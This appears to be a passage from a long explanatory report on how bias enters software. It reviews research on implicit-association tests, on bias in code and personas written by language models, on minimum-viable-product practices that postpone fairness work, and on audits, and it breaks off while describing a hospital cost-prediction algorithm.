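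Later, larger analyses still do not support using the test to judge individuals. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered 217 reports and 36,071 people. The IAT and self-report each slightly improved the prediction of behaviour beyond what the other achieved, with standardised effects of 0.14 and 0.11. Results varied enormously with method. Thirteen studies with the most suitable designs, including a close match between what the test measured and the behaviour studied, averaged 0.37, while six with the least suitable averaged 0.02. Most of the studies were far too small. Replication Index, a website critical of the test, puts the overall correlation from this work at 0.097. A still larger analysis, *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), pooled 1,108 studies and again found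 small separate effects, with the larger one for explicit attitudes.

Defenders and critics have since run a study together. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, gave 2,114 white Americans tests of this general kind and laboratory tasks that measure discrimination. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had also co-written the critical analysis of 2013. Self-report explained about 45% of the differences in behaviour, and the indirect tests explained about another 2.5%. The collaborators agree that both optimists and pessimists can find support in this. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that the team included no critic trained in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Its more basic objection is that a model with a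 single attitude often fits the data as well as one with separate implicit and explicit attitudes. If so, the IAT may be a noisy measure of attitudes that people would report if asked.

Cowgill and colleagues' null result is therefore roughly what one would expect even if associations had some effect. Their IAT measured associations between gender and careers, but the engineers' programs predicted maths scores, so the test matched the task less closely than in the best studies. Even if all 400 engineers took the IAT, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. A closer match can give clearer results, as in Owen and Rury (2025), who gave a gender and science IAT to undergraduates, most of them in their first semester. Men whose scores were one standard deviation higher, meaning that they linked men with science more strongly, were 7 to 9 percentage points more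 likely to plan a degree in science or technology. Women with similarly higher scores were 8 to 10 points less likely to do so. These differences are sizeable, but they concern what people choose for themselves, not how they treat others.

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, describe the view that a biased score may reflect a person's social surroundings more than the person. This would fit the findings on imagined users, where the public and the professionals had much the same default. If nearly everyone in a culture pictures a man, comparing engineers will reveal little about the effect of that default. It would also be hard to fix the problem by hiring people with low scores.

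### Developers at work

Neither experiment involved developers doing their ordinary jobs. Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale from the Trenches*, sat beside ten developers at an American start-up, for up to an hour each, while the developers thought aloud. They were looking for cognitive biases, systematic departures from good reasoning such as clinging to a first guess. These biases can affect how people tackle any problem and need not involve social groups. An earlier review by Mohanani and colleagues, *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), covered 65 studies of such biases, none of which involved observing developers in their workplaces.

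The researchers recorded 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or changing a line, and judged that 953 of them (45.7%) involved at least one bias. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 80% of the biased actions, compared with 31% of the rest. The paper reports that reversing biased actions took 34.5% of the total time, but the seconds it lists (7,839 out of 21,407) come to 36.6%.

These figures probably overstate how much trouble biases cause. The most common category was fixation, or sticking to an initial idea despite evidence against it. An observer is most likely to call something fixation when the idea turns out to be wrong, and wrong ideas get reversed, so part of the link between bias and reversed work comes from the definition. The count also rests on ten people at one company. In interviews, 16 developers, most of them at the same company, agreed that such biases are frequent,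 but they were giving impressions rather than counts. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) builds on the study's figures without repeating the observations, and nobody seems to have replicated them.

The category closest to the library's problem is "resort to default", in which a developer uses whatever is already there without asking whether it fits. One developer copied code for reading a data file and assumed its settings were correct. The tests failed, and she found that the code needed updating. The researchers saw 62 actions of this kind, and the developers reversed every one. If the library's developer copied her three-letter rule in the same way, she had no reason to go back to it, because her tests passed.

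### From the picture to the product

Sim and colleagues asked people to imagine a user without giving them one to work from. The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' study didn't have to do this. Before they began coding, someone had decided that the program would predict maths scores, chosen which details to record, including gender, and defined success as accuracy across a representative population. Even if an engineer had pictured only men, the program would still have had to score every woman in the file. The equivalent at the library would be to give the developers a list of 20,000 real residents and pay them for each one the form accepted. They would soon remove the rule against two-letter surnames. Normally, developers have no such list and have to imagine who their users are.

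So it can be true both that designers picture a default user and that less biased programmers don't write less biased programs, at least when someone else has already defined the task. Men and women differed widely in whom they imagined but not detectably in how biased their programs were, which could also mean that the imagined user rarely affects the finished product. The closest thing to a direct test is research on personas. Sim and colleagues cite a study in which gender-neutral personas led to more inclusive design ideas than gendered ones did, although more inclusive ideas may not lead to a more inclusive product. By contrast, GenderMag, a method for finding faults in software, deliberately uses gendered personas.

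A study that connected the imagined user to the finished software would have to let developers make the early design choices themselves. Researchers could ask a large group of developers whom they imagine using a library's website and, some weeks later, have them build its registration form from a brief that doesn't specify the fields. Independent testers would try each form with real residents' details and count the rejections. If the developers who had imagined the narrowest range of people built the forms that rejected the most residents, that would suggest a link, but those developers might also be less experienced or more hurried. To find out whether the imagined user was the cause, researchers would randomly assign half the developers a brief that describes Sarah Collins and the other half one that describes Sutrisno. The testers would then concentrate on people whom neither brief brings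 to mind, such as Ng or someone with no fixed address.

The study would have to be large. If 30% of the forms in one group excluded someone and 45% did in the other, researchers would need about 160 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as many as in Sim and colleagues' largest group of experienced participants, and each developer would have to build a form rather than fill in a questionnaire.

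## Does the bias change when AI writes the software?

Many people now ask a large language model (an AI system that produces text or code from a written request), instead of a developer, to build software without specifying the fields. Researchers have shown that models often write unfair rules when race or sex is available as an input, and that they build web pages some disabled people can't use properly. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model would reject the name Ng more or less often than the library's developer did.

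### What a short request leaves open

Suppose the head librarian types, "Make a web page where residents can register for a library card." The model has to decide everything else, including whether a name takes one box or two, how short a surname can be, which titles and genders the lists offer, whether an address needs a house number, which country is already filled in, how the error message is worded and how pale its text is. If it adds sample members to show her the page working, it also picks their names.

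People call this vibe coding when the person requesting the software judges it by trying it out and doesn't read the code. *Vibe Coding* (2025) defines it as a person describing what the program should do and how it should feel, while an AI agent selects the data structures, interface elements and wording. The library's original project had a persona, a user story and a requirement, any of which an outsider could have objected to. Here the AI turns the librarian's sentence directly into a database. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a team without a stable specification can explain why a piece of code exists only by reconstructing a conversation that it rarely keeps. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' own accounts, lists the quick assembly of first versions and uncritical trust in unchecked code among its themes.

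As a partial remedy, *AfterVibe* (2026) proposes extracting a written specification from the session and having a model rebuild the program from it. If one version requires a surname and another doesn't, the librarian learns that her request didn't specify whether to require one. But if the model requires a surname every time, comparing the versions won't reveal that gap in her request.

### Race and gender in generated code

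Early research used blatant prompts. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Liu and colleagues (2023) asked models to complete functions with names like `find_disgusting_people`. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang (2023) tested five models on less loaded tasks and found gender bias in 13% to 49% of the code, depending on the model. Rewording the prompt helped little, but having the model revise its code using the test results helped a great deal, and cut one measure of GPT-4's bias from 59.88% to 4.79%.

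*Bias Unveiled* (2024) introduced a testing framework called Solar, which Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) extended in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*. In one task, the model receives a definition of a person that includes gender, religion, university subject and level of communication skills, and has to complete a function that returns whether the person is suitable as a journalist. Solar then runs the function on people who differ only in one sensitive attribute and counts any difference in the results as bias. One function accepted anyone who had studied journalism unless they were transgender.

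Across 343 such tasks, the share of biased programs from four models, all now old, ranged from 28% for CodeLlama to 61% for GPT-3.5. Rabbi and colleagues then told the models to be fair and impartial developers and to think step by step, which increased bias in three of the four (Claude 3 Haiku's rate rose from 36% to 49%). A separate review process worked better, reducing GPT-3.5's rate from 48.4% to 16.9% after three rounds. In this process, one prompt listed the attributes that the task required and ruled out the rest, another checked the code against that list, and a third rewrote any code that failed.

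In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to write scoring functions for job applicants, university applicants and patients, after showing them an example that ignored sensitive attributes. A program then read the code and extracted the points each group would get. Most models favoured university applicants whose parents were rich or had doctorates. The FairCoder score is R + E − RE, where R is the share of responses that leave out sensitive attributes and E measures how evenly the rest treat the groups. A model whose preferences cancelled out across its responses would therefore get a perfect score even if every program it wrote was unfair to somebody.

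Du and colleagues also had models write test cases, and most models showed more bias in these than in the functions. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.86 for functions to 0.75 for tests. When the task called for someone at high risk of HIV, models frequently invented a Black man. This matters for the librarian's sample members, because a vibe coder uses invented people to check whether the page works.

Newer studies show how much the rate depends on the prompt. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write functions to judge credit risk. They switched the sex of each of 1,000 people in a German dataset and called a function biased if more than a tenth of its decisions changed. When the prompt required the function to use every attribute, 62% were biased by sex, which largely reflects the instruction. When the model could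 choose which attributes to use, 21% were. For functions that predicted who earned over $50,000 in American census data, none were biased by race, but 78% were biased by sex and 99% by age. Using sex and age may well make those predictions more accurate, but the predictions become unfair when someone uses them to decide, say, who gets a loan.

*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, by giving them a list of attributes they could choose from. For the same tasks, the models wrote either plain if-statements or a machine learning pipeline, which is code that prepares data and trains a model on it. Sensitive attributes influenced the result in about 59% of cases with if-statements and 88% with pipelines. The models were selective about which attributes they used. Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only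 11% of the irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour. Instructions to avoid bias did not close the gap between the two kinds of program.

It isn't clear how serious a problem the 88% figure represents. A pipeline that takes race as an input may or may not produce unfair predictions, depending on its training data, and one that leaves race out can still use a proxy for it. But the figure does show that models seldom leave out race or sex when a developer hasn't given a reason to include them.

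In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine openly available models write less biased code when they reason first. On FairCoder's tasks, reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 0.64 to 0.40. But nearly all of the improvement came from four models whose code also got much worse, with quality scores falling by between 24% and 70%. For the other five, the average share fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The researchers measured bias by looking for scoring rules that treat groups differently, so code too broken to contain such a rule would count as unbiased. One model's reasoning included a warning against disadvantaging certain groups, but its code gave a point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

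### Do people ask for programs like these?

All of these benchmarks give the model sensitive attributes and ask it to judge people. Some real software does this, such as the selection program at St George's, which would fit FairCoder's admissions task well. Most requests are probably more like the librarian's. For an accessibility study, *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 748 websites that people had built with AI help and published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The largest categories were web apps (194), business pages (52), content sites (39) and portfolios (31). This suggests that scoring people is not a typical request, but the sample can't show how rare such requests are, because companies don't usually publish their hiring software on GitHub.

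A 61% rate on Solar therefore doesn't mean that 61% of AI-written programs are biased. If 2% of requests (an invented figure) invited a model to use race or sex, and it did so unfairly in half of them, 1% of programs would be affected. The benchmarks also miss faults like the library's. A form that rejects two-letter surnames but has no field for race would pass Solar, because Solar changes only the attributes on its list, which doesn't include surnames.

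Gupta and colleagues instead used programming puzzles that had nothing to do with people. They described the developer the model was helping, using 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience, and checked over 35,000 programs. Compared with a prompt that described nobody, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose for every description. These opposite effects look more like sensitivity to extra text than a consistent penalty for particular groups.

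### Pages that work, but not for everyone

Research on accessibility (how well people with disabilities can use a product) provides better evidence about ordinary requests. Huq and colleagues had coding agents build 90 websites from descriptions of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal. The descriptions didn't mention accessibility. The agents used recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5. Scripts then used each site as a visitor would, filling in forms and opening pages, while three automatic checkers compared what appeared with W3C's accessibility guidelines.

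Eighty of the 90 sites passed every test of whether they did what the prompt asked, but none was fully accessible. On average, 80 elements per site broke a guideline. Every site had some text with too little contrast against its background. In 27 of the 30 versions of the meal planner, the site most like a registration form, some boxes or menus lacked a reliable label in the code. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind person, may then announce a box without saying what belongs in it. In nearly half of the runs with readable reasoning, the agent mentioned accessibility, but no agent ran a check for it.

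Sonnet 5's sites averaged 92.9 out of 100 for accessibility, and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 84.8. More reasoning effort made no detectable difference. The researchers then rebuilt 24 of the sites with a "Skill", a file of instructions on accessibility that the agent could consult. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1, but the score for working correctly fell from 97.4 to 78.4. A narrower Skill with scripts for testing contrast raised accessibility about as much and lowered correctness by only three points, and less consistently. Some repairs created new barriers, such as hidden labels that didn't match the visible words, which can confuse software that lets people operate a page by speaking. Three blind testers each tried three pairs of sites. They found fewer problems with the general Skill in five of the nine comparisons, the same number in three and more in one.

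None of this shows that AI has made websites less accessible, since Huq and colleagues had no human-built sites for comparison. They note that in earlier studies, models' code was slightly more accessible than human developers' code.

### Personas written by a model

A team can also ask a model to invent a persona like Sarah Collins, and the result will probably look convincing. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a case study at a design agency in which participants struggled to tell AI-written personas from human-written ones, particularly for a maker of door and window fittings. But human-written personas are also invented, so this similarity is not evidence that the AI-written ones resemble real customers.

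AI-written personas look worse when compared with people's own answers. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that in Bangladesh, human responses got higher ratings than a model's in every category of persona. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research in which models made members of demographic groups too alike and had trouble representing minorities. Small changes to the prompt could substantially alter how a persona came across, especially for marginalised groups. Another comparison, cited in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), found that AI-written personas seemed informative and consistent but often relied on stereotypes. *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025) tested personas that designers can talk to, and participants worried that these would narrow their view of users.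 That worry is not a measured effect, and none of these studies followed a persona through to a finished product.

The danger is greatest when simulated users replace testers. If a model plays fifty residents and gives each a first name and a surname, the library's form passes, just as it did with the developers' fifty invented members. If the librarian asked for a Javanese resident with only one name, such as Sutrisno, a current model would probably produce a believable one. But she would have to know that such people exist, or think to ask the model whose names might not fit the form.

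### One default in many products

The main argument that AI makes the bias worse is that it can repeat the same choice across many services. Suppose Ng uses five local services, and each has a one in ten chance of rejecting her surname. If five developers made their choices independently, the chance that all five services reject her is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If all five copy a single default from one model, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of rejections is 0.5 in both cases, but the shared default makes it far more likely that she can't use any of the services.

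Human developers aren't independent either. They copy old forms, and the experiments on imagined users found that most developers picture much the same person. So the difference is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, and nobody has measured it for names or addresses. There are some signs of repetition in other areas. All four models in Huq and colleagues' study produced text with poor contrast on every site. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) describes research on "provider bias", in which models kept choosing certain companies' services, such as Google's or Amazon's, even when the user had specified another. On race, however, Rabbi and colleagues found that different models leaned towards different groups. A single model's output also varies. When Huq and colleagues repeated the same prompt with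 the same agent and settings, the best and worst of three accessibility scores were 6.6 points apart on average.

Repetition could also help the library. A developer can write a rule once, such as "accept a name of any length", and have an agent apply it to every form. Nobody seems to have tested this with names, but the accessibility Skills are a close parallel. They suggest that the rule would help, and that someone should then check that the form still works.

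Models can also review every field for very little money. Basha and colleagues had models check generated Python code for several kinds of bias, including lists of options that leave out some identities, as the library's gender field does. Gemini found 95.7% of the biased code, and 84% of what it flagged was biased. But the researchers had built their collection from code already known for bias. Biased lines are rarer in an ordinary program, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false. Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) report in *InterA11y* that agents with purpose-built tools detected 79% of accessibility errors of ten common kinds.

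An AI reviewer can miss the same biases as the AI that wrote the code. In Rabbi and colleagues' review process, bias by race, gender and religion almost disappeared, but bias by employment status fell only from 22% to 17%. According to the researchers, the model associates employment with income, so it treated a condition about employment as reasonable both when writing the code and when checking it. Such a condition would be reasonable for some benefits, so this case is hard for people to judge too. A model that assumes people have surnames could likewise approve the library's form.

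The same study gives some reason to put the effort in earlier. Rabbi and colleagues also split the work among several copies of GPT-3.5, giving each a role from a traditional software team. Without a tester, 21% of the programs were biased. When they also removed the copy that wrote the requirements, the figure rose to 37%. This was a single run with an old model, but the result fits the library case, where the mistake about surnames began in the requirement.

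## Does shipping a minimum viable product make the bias worse?

Shipping a minimum viable product (MVP), the smallest version that a team can release to learn from real users, probably makes bias worse if the team never checks whom that version fails. In interviews, many people who build software describe postponing fairness work or leaving it out. But none of the studies below compares teams that released early with teams that released later, and an early release can also expose a false assumption while it is still easy to correct.

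### What an MVP is for

The entrepreneur Eric Ries, who popularised the term, defined an MVP in *Minimum Viable Product* (2009), a post on his blog Startup Lessons Learned, as the version of a new product that gives a team the "maximum amount of validated learning about customers with the least effort". He warned that, despite the name, the aim is not to make minimal products. An MVP adds work, because the team has to talk to customers or analyse what they do. One of his companies had spent almost five years on a product before launching it, and a later one, IMVU, took six months to build its first version. He thought even two weeks was too long to spend on a feature that turned out to interest nobody, since a simple advertisement would have shown the lack of interest sooner.

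*Building the Minimum Viable Product* (Ries, 2009) presents the minimum viable product (MVP) as a middle way between two approaches. Some teams work in secret for years to get everything right, then discover that customers don't want the result. Others release whatever they have and do what customers ask, but even a few customers can have many opinions. Ries advises a team to take what it believes is the minimum and halve it three times. The team can later add anything customers complain is missing. An MVP may not be a working product. Nivi (2009), who interviewed Ries, writes that it is often an advertisement, a slide or a web page that takes a day or a week to make.

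An advertisement for online library cards wouldn't ask for Ng's surname, so it wouldn't reject her. The risk of bias begins when people have to use the first version to get something they need, and it grows if the team builds the rest of the product on that version.

### Whom the first version leaves out

Suppose the library's team plans 16 features for its website and halves the list three times. The two that remain are registering for a card and reserving a book. The 14 it drops include pages in other languages, registration without a fixed address, and a way for staff to override the form when it rejects someone. Sarah Collins, the team's imagined resident, needs none of these. Features that few people use look the most dispensable, so each round of cuts is likely to bring the website closer to what the default user needs, even though the team only meant to cut features.

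Cutting can also make a form fairer, because developers often create the problem by adding something. Without the three-letter rule, the library's form would have accepted Ng. A team that took Ries's advice literally might also drop the title and gender questions. If each of six required fields independently blocked 2% of residents (an invented figure), the form would block 11.4% of them. With two such fields, it would block 4%. A small first release therefore allows more people to complete the form if the team cuts questions, but excludes some if the team cuts the alternatives for people the questions don't fit.

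An MVP's first users may not reveal who is missing. Ries wants an MVP to reach "early evangelists", who can see what the product will become and forgive what it lacks. Their patience helps a team find out whether anybody wants the product, but it also means they complain less. They may also resemble the founders, if the founders find them through friends and colleagues or appeal to people with similar interests. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies. One said that the extensive scientific references on the product's website had brought in good early adopters. Those users presumably shared the founder's respect for science, but this is only one anecdote, and none of the interview studies measured how closely first users resemble founders.

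### Work that waits for a later version

A team usually puts the work it cuts into a backlog, a list of later work in order of priority. Problems that affect few people often go there as "edge cases", which the team treats as too rare to design for. Suppose "accept people with only one name" is 30th on the library's list. A team that finishes ten items a fortnight should reach it in six weeks. But if ten higher-ranked items arrive every fortnight, it will still be 30th a year later. Sutrisno will still be unable to register under his real name, even though nobody decided to exclude him.

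At an event in London, Ustek-Spilda asked a developer who had just started a company making wearable devices whether she faced any ethical challenges (*Do-ers v. Postpon-ers*). The developer replied that "ethics never makes it into my ever-growing to-do list", though she might have time for it one day. Ustek-Spilda heard versions of this answer repeatedly.

People sometimes give fairness priority when they rank features. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), 27 pairs of software engineering students ranked user stories by priority. They generally favoured stories that promoted equal treatment and rejected those that threatened it. The 13 pairs that the researchers classed as LGBTQ-diverse rejected the risky stories more consistently than the other 14. But the students were ranking stories for a study and had no product of their own to release. The stories also had fairness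 implications that the students could notice, whereas a story such as "As a resident, I want to enter my first name and surname" looks harmless.

Developers can also postpone ethical questions because they don't regard the first version as a real product. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, interviewed eight people from three Finnish health-care projects. The projects were a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, a diagnostic tool based on speech recognition, and an indoor navigation aid. The researchers chose health care because they expected ethics to get more attention there than elsewhere. All three teams were short of time and money, and customers were already trying out their prototypes.

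Several interviewees said they had not considered ethics because they were building a prototype. The data analyst on the marginalisation tool called it an experiment without any real issues of responsibility. None of the teams had discussed how their system might affect people, though the developers could think of possible harms when asked. The analyst, for instance, said the tool could affect how a region distributes money or lead a school to take useless action, but added that no one was going to die because of it.

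Ries justifies releasing an incomplete product by what the team will learn from it, but these teams had done little to prepare to learn about harm. Only the diagnostic team described a way to monitor errors once people were using its system, and no team had a plan for unexpected behaviour. One developer said they simply gave users the system to test, with a note that it was still under development.

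The study covers only part of the question, because Vakkuri and colleagues asked about accountability, responsibility and transparency but not about whether the systems treated groups differently. Five of the eight interviewees were junior staff, who might have left such questions to others even on a slower project.

### When fairness has no owner or deadline

In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) directly asked 26 people who had worked on AI projects across 23 countries about fairness. When discussing how to balance fairness against performance, ease of use and deadlines, 16 described leaving it out of the decision altogether, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. Two of those four said they would extend a deadline for it.

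Sixteen people (not necessarily the same ones) also put missing features ahead of fairness, and one called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Five put fairness first or gave the two equal weight, three neglected fairness entirely, and two said it depended on the feature. A data science manager said that fairness would lose priority unless someone framed it as a product requirement. A developer on another project said there had been no trade-off because the project had no fairness requirement. In projects like these, a client is waiting for the missing feature, but there may be no one responsible for fixing a fairness problem by a certain date.

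Some large companies employ people to work on fairness, but this doesn't guarantee them a say in product decisions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Eighteen were at companies with at least 80,000 employees, so the findings mostly concern big firms rather than start-ups. Most of these staff could measure a problem but could not make a product team correct it. One was brought in before a major launch and told that there were three months left and that it didn't matter what the ethics team found. An engineer whose team had added a fairness measure to the company's testing platform said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem.

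Several interviewees described conflicts over the minimum viable product. Product teams would accept the bare minimum that worked, while ethics staff wanted a higher standard. The product teams' goals typically ran from two weeks to three months, too short for work such as collecting new data, so they often chose quick patches instead. Before public demonstrations of new products, one company introduced a blocklist across all its systems, and the list broke some of them.

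Some ethics staff adapted by agreeing with product teams to spread repairs over several releases. This applies Ries's logic to fairness, and it could work well if the later repairs had fixed dates. Formal reviews before each release also gave ethics staff more power, but the warning about the three-month deadline came from a company that already had such reviews.

### How an overall success rate hides a group

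A team also has to decide when its first version is good enough to launch, and may use a single figure for all users. Suppose the library will launch its form if no more than 5% of registration attempts fail. It tests the form with 10,000 residents, 5% of whom belong to a group whose names often break the rules.

| Residents | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 2% | 190 |
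| Smaller group | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2.9% | 290 |

The form passes easily, although people in the smaller group are ten times as likely to fail, because the group is too small to raise the overall rate much. If the group's share of users is p, its failure rate is b and everyone else's is a, the overall rate is (1 − p)a + pb. With p at 5% and a at 2%, the total stays within the limit until b reaches 62%. The library could reject three in five members of the group and still launch. If the group made up more than a sixth of users, its 20% failure rate would stop the launch.

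Prioritising repairs by their effect on the overall failure rate can also favour the majority. Halving the majority's failure rate, from 2% to 1%, would reduce the overall rate by 0.95 percentage points. Cutting the smaller group's rate from 20% to 2%, to match the majority's, would reduce it by only 0.9. A developer using this measure would help the majority first, even though the gap between the groups would widen. If the 100 people whom the form rejected give up, their group falls from 5% of those who tried to register to 4.1% of those who succeeded, which makes its problems look even rarer.

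A small trial makes the pattern harder to see. Among 200 residents, about ten would belong to the minority group, and two of them would fail, as would about four people from the majority. Six failures in 200 attempts look random. Developers can address this by setting a maximum failure rate for each group and testing enough people from each, but the British government launched its online passport photo checker after judging its overall performance good enough.

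Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, 11 of whom used general measures of performance, such as accuracy, instead of measuring fairness. Twelve did little or no evaluation of fairness, and only three used measures designed to compare groups or individuals. One researcher said of a Covid-19 dataset that a model was fair if its accuracy was over 80%. By that standard, the library's form would be fair, since 97.1% of attempts succeed.

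Investors and clients can add to the pressure for one impressive figure. An entrepreneur told Winecoff and Watkins that the company had to report at least 90% accuracy, and would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if necessary. Top 3 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the system's three best guesses, and top 5 allows five guesses, so the score rises even though the system hasn't improved. Another entrepreneur used varied data so that his product would work for more people, and found that his results looked worse than those of competitors with more uniform data.

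This can happen even if the products are identical. Suppose two companies sell the same system, which is right 98% of the time for one group and 80% for another. A company that tests it only on the first group can advertise 98%, while one that tests it on equal numbers from both must report 89%. An investor who sees only those two figures would back the company that tested only the first group.

Some of the entrepreneurs resisted such pressures, and three had designed their algorithms to work equally well across demographic groups. Others knew about racial bias in AI but thought it was irrelevant to their own models, or a priority only in fields such as health care and finance. Ignorance and lack of time do not seem to have been the main obstacles for this second group.

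Work that serves small groups can be hard to justify in large companies too. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues about a plan to promote local community content, which the product team resisted because such a small part of the platform would not improve its main metrics. A fairness specialist said there was virtually no way to get a problem fixed if it carried no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would seriously hurt the product's results.

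### Is early release the cause?

None of these studies shows that releasing early causes bias, because none compares fast with slow development. The experiment with student pairs varied who was in the pair but not how long they had. *A Systematic Mapping Study and Practitioner Insights* (2023) reviewed 33 studies of MVP development published by the end of 2020. It grouped the practices by how teams come up with an MVP, judge whether it is feasible, estimate the effort and evaluate the result. Evaluation could include checking which users the product works poorly for, but the review had no separate category for unequal treatment.

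Interviews are good evidence that some teams put fairness off, and of the reasons people give. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers recruited people through channels such as LinkedIn and personal contacts instead of sampling at random. Winecoff and Watkins say their sample is not meant to represent AI start-ups in general. None of the four interview studies tested the products for bias, and how much a team talks about fairness may not reflect how fair its product is.

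The effect of haste is also hard to separate from other causes. The Finnish teams had little time, but they also had little money and many junior staff, and nobody had asked them to address ethics. A developer who blames the deadline might not have checked the product's fairness even with another six months. When Boufaied and colleagues asked what made fairness difficult, only one person named lack of time, while 12 named problems with data.

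Lack of time may still partly explain the answers about data. An engineer in Ecuador said that her model, trained on American images, kept making mistakes with Black people, and that her company had its own team to create and label data. Creating and labeling data takes time, so a team with a close deadline might well describe the same problem as "not enough data". The interviews can't show how often this happens.

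Slow projects can also produce biased software. At St George's, Dr Franglen's repeated adjustments only brought the admissions program closer to the selection panel's biased choices. More time would have helped applicants only if someone had used it to question whether the program should copy the panel.

### What an early release can reveal

The best argument for releasing early is that a team may need outside users to discover assumptions it doesn't know it is making. If 2% of residents have two-letter surnames, ten testers will probably include none of them, but the first hundred members of the public have an 87% chance of including at least one, provided they are a fair sample of the town. The library could then correct the rule before other programs came to depend on it, avoiding fairness debt, the work of correcting such shortcuts later. If it had spent another year developing the software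 before release, it would probably have built more around the same mistake.

Some of the ethics staff in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues accepted a version of this argument. They thought a company could not foresee every problem with a new technology and had to see how people used it. One approved of marketing a product as highly experimental, because everyone would then expect mistakes. This approach is easier to accept for a chatbot that people try out of curiosity than for a form they need to complete or a tool that helps a doctor diagnose them.

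The argument also depends on the library hearing about the failure. If only one in ten rejected residents complains, the chance of at least one complaint among the first hundred users falls from 87% to 18%, no better than the team's chance of finding a two-letter surname among its ten testers. Those who don't complain may give up or invent a longer name. Ries says the worst fate for a product is that nobody cares, because the team then gets no feedback. But people who can't get past the first page are often silent too. If few Chinese residents register, the library could conclude that they don't want cards and give their problems an even lower priority. It could avoid this by recording every entry the form rejects, as long as someone reads the list and recognises "Ng" as a name.

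Interviewees who worked on generative AI told Ahlawat and colleagues that people inside their companies had known about some of the problems that dominated the news after a public release, but had not prioritized fixing them. The companies learned little about these problems from the release, but it did make them public, and ethics staff reported having more control over products during a crisis than at other times.

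## What do tests of systems in use find?

Tests have found large disparities between groups in some systems in use and small or no disparities in others. Several recent AI models that judged job applications slightly favored Black applicants in tests. An outside test can expose a problem that a company never looked for, or found but didn't fix. But it usually shows only that results are unequal. Researchers isolated the design decision behind the disparity and measured its effect in only one of the four cases below.

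### Three ways to run an audit

An auditor can submit pairs of inputs that differ in one trait. At the library, these could be two registrations that are identical except for the surname, Ng on one and Nash on the other. If the form accepts only Nash, the surname must be the reason. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending fictitious applications under different names and counting the replies. This method rules out other explanations for a difference, but it detects only the system's response to the trait the auditor changed. The auditor also invents the cases, so the result doesn't show how many real people lose out.

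A benchmark test runs a system on inputs with known correct answers, such as recordings with accurate transcripts or photographs of identified people, and compares error rates between groups. It shows how well the system works for each group, provided the sample resembles the people who use it. It is less useful for explaining why the error rates differ, because groups can differ in several ways at once. For example, speakers from two towns may have different accents, vocabulary and microphones.

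An auditor with access to an organisation's records can compare the system's decisions about real people with what happened to them later. This comes closest to measuring actual harm, but the organisation has to hand over the data, and some outcomes are missing. An auditor at St George's could have compared the admissions program's scores with the exam results of students the school admitted, but could not have known how the rejected applicants would have done.

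### Cost in place of need

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to records from a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Health systems apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

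The developers got from the hospital's aim to a number in several steps:

1. The hospital wants to help the patients who will benefit most, which nobody can observe in advance.
2. It assumes that the sickest patients will benefit most, so the task becomes predicting who will need the most care.
3. Need has no single measure, but insurers record every bill. The developers therefore used a patient's total medical costs in the coming year as a proxy for need.
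4. The program learned to predict those costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and spending. The developers left race out.
5. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how sick Black patients are.

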